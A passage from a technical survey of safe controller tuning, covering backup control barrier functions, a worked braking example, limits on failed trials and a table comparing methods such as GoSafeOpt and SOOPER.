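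The verified backup $k_b$ only has to keep the machine inside a small backup set. Outside it, an expansion controller $k_e$ takes over. The two form a combined controller

$$k(x) = (1 - \eta(x))\,k_e(x) + \eta(x)\,k_b(x),$$

where $\eta$ changes smoothly from 0 to 1 as the state approaches the backup set and equals 1 everywhere inside it. A state is recoverable if the combined controller brings the machine from there into the backup set within a time $T$ and respects all limits on the way. Once inside, the machine stays there, because only $k_b$ is active. The expansion controller therefore does not need a safety proof of its own.

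For example, an electric car moving towards a wall at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop if its backup controller slows it by 4 m/s² and then holds it still. An expansion controller that runs the motor in full reverse slows the car by 8 m/s². It could not serve as the backup because it would drive the car backwards after stopping it. But it can slow the car to 2 m/s within 24.75 m, and the backup can then stop it in another 0.5 m. Ignoring the short transition between the two, the car is now recoverable from 25.25 m instead of 50 m, so a controller under test can keep operating much closer to the wall.

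van Wijk and colleagues also let the expansion controller adapt during operation by choosing from a family of controllers. Their method needs the equations of motion to predict the trajectory under the combined controller. GoSafeOpt makes no such predictions and cannot chain controllers in this way, so each stored backup has to keep the rest of the trial safe by itself.

An engineer could use a barrier function as a safety filter while ordinary Bayesian optimization searches for better parameters. The optimizer could then try parameters in any region, and no trial would have to end early. Each score would measure the tested controller together with the filter's corrections, so the best parameters might be unsafe without the filter, and it would have to stay in the finished machine.

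### Accepting some failures

If the machine can survive a few failures, the engineer can set a limit on unsafe trials and use a method such as EIC, which had 7 and 10 failures in its two pendulum runs. The limit can strongly affect how well a method does. On the function with four isolated peaks, Kim and colleagues found that the cautious evolutionary algorithm did well with no limit but very poorly when the first unsafe trial ended the search.

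Another option is to accept some risk in every trial. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) proposes treating a parameter as safe if the upper confidence bound of its constraint meets the limit, which lets the search reach separate safe regions. However, by the paper's formula, if the bound is one standard deviation above the prediction, a parameter that just passes has only a 16 per cent probability of being safe. Guaranteeing more than 50 per cent requires a bound below the prediction. That is a lower confidence bound again, so parameters far from all trials no longer pass unless the model predicts from the start that they are safe.

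### Comparing the routes

The table includes GoSafeOpt and the structured kernels described earlier for comparison. Each guarantee holds only if the knowledge in the second column is correct.

| Route | Knowledge required | Interrupted trials | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoSafeOpt | A safe seed, a norm bound, $L_a$, $L_x$ and $\Xi$ | Discards most measurements and may repeat the trial later | All trials safe with high probability; finds the best parameters if they are discoverable |
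| Structured kernel | A pattern in the constraint that continues across the gap | Does not interrupt trials | All trials safe with high probability; no general guarantee of reaching the optimum |
| Data from a related task | Source data from the far region and a reliable estimate of how much the tasks differ there | Does not interrupt trials | A chosen probability of safety for each trial; none for optimality |
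| Several seeds with SafeOpt | A safe setting in each region, a norm bound and $L_a$ | Does not interrupt trials | All trials safe with high probability; finds the best parameters within reach of any seed |
| Recovery-based shielding | A linear backup, its invariant set and bounds on disturbances | Uses all movements to improve the model | A limit on the probability of a violation once the model is calibrated; none for optimality |
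| SOOPER | A prior that is cautious from every state, and regularity constants for the dynamics, reward and cost | Uses all movements to improve the model | Expected cost within the budget; converges to the best safe policy |
| Backup control barrier functions | The equations of motion, a verified backup and an expansion controller | Corrects commands instead of ending the trial | The machine stays within its limits; does not search for an optimum |
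| Permitted failures with EIC | The number of failures that the machine can survive | Does not interrupt trials | None for individual trials |
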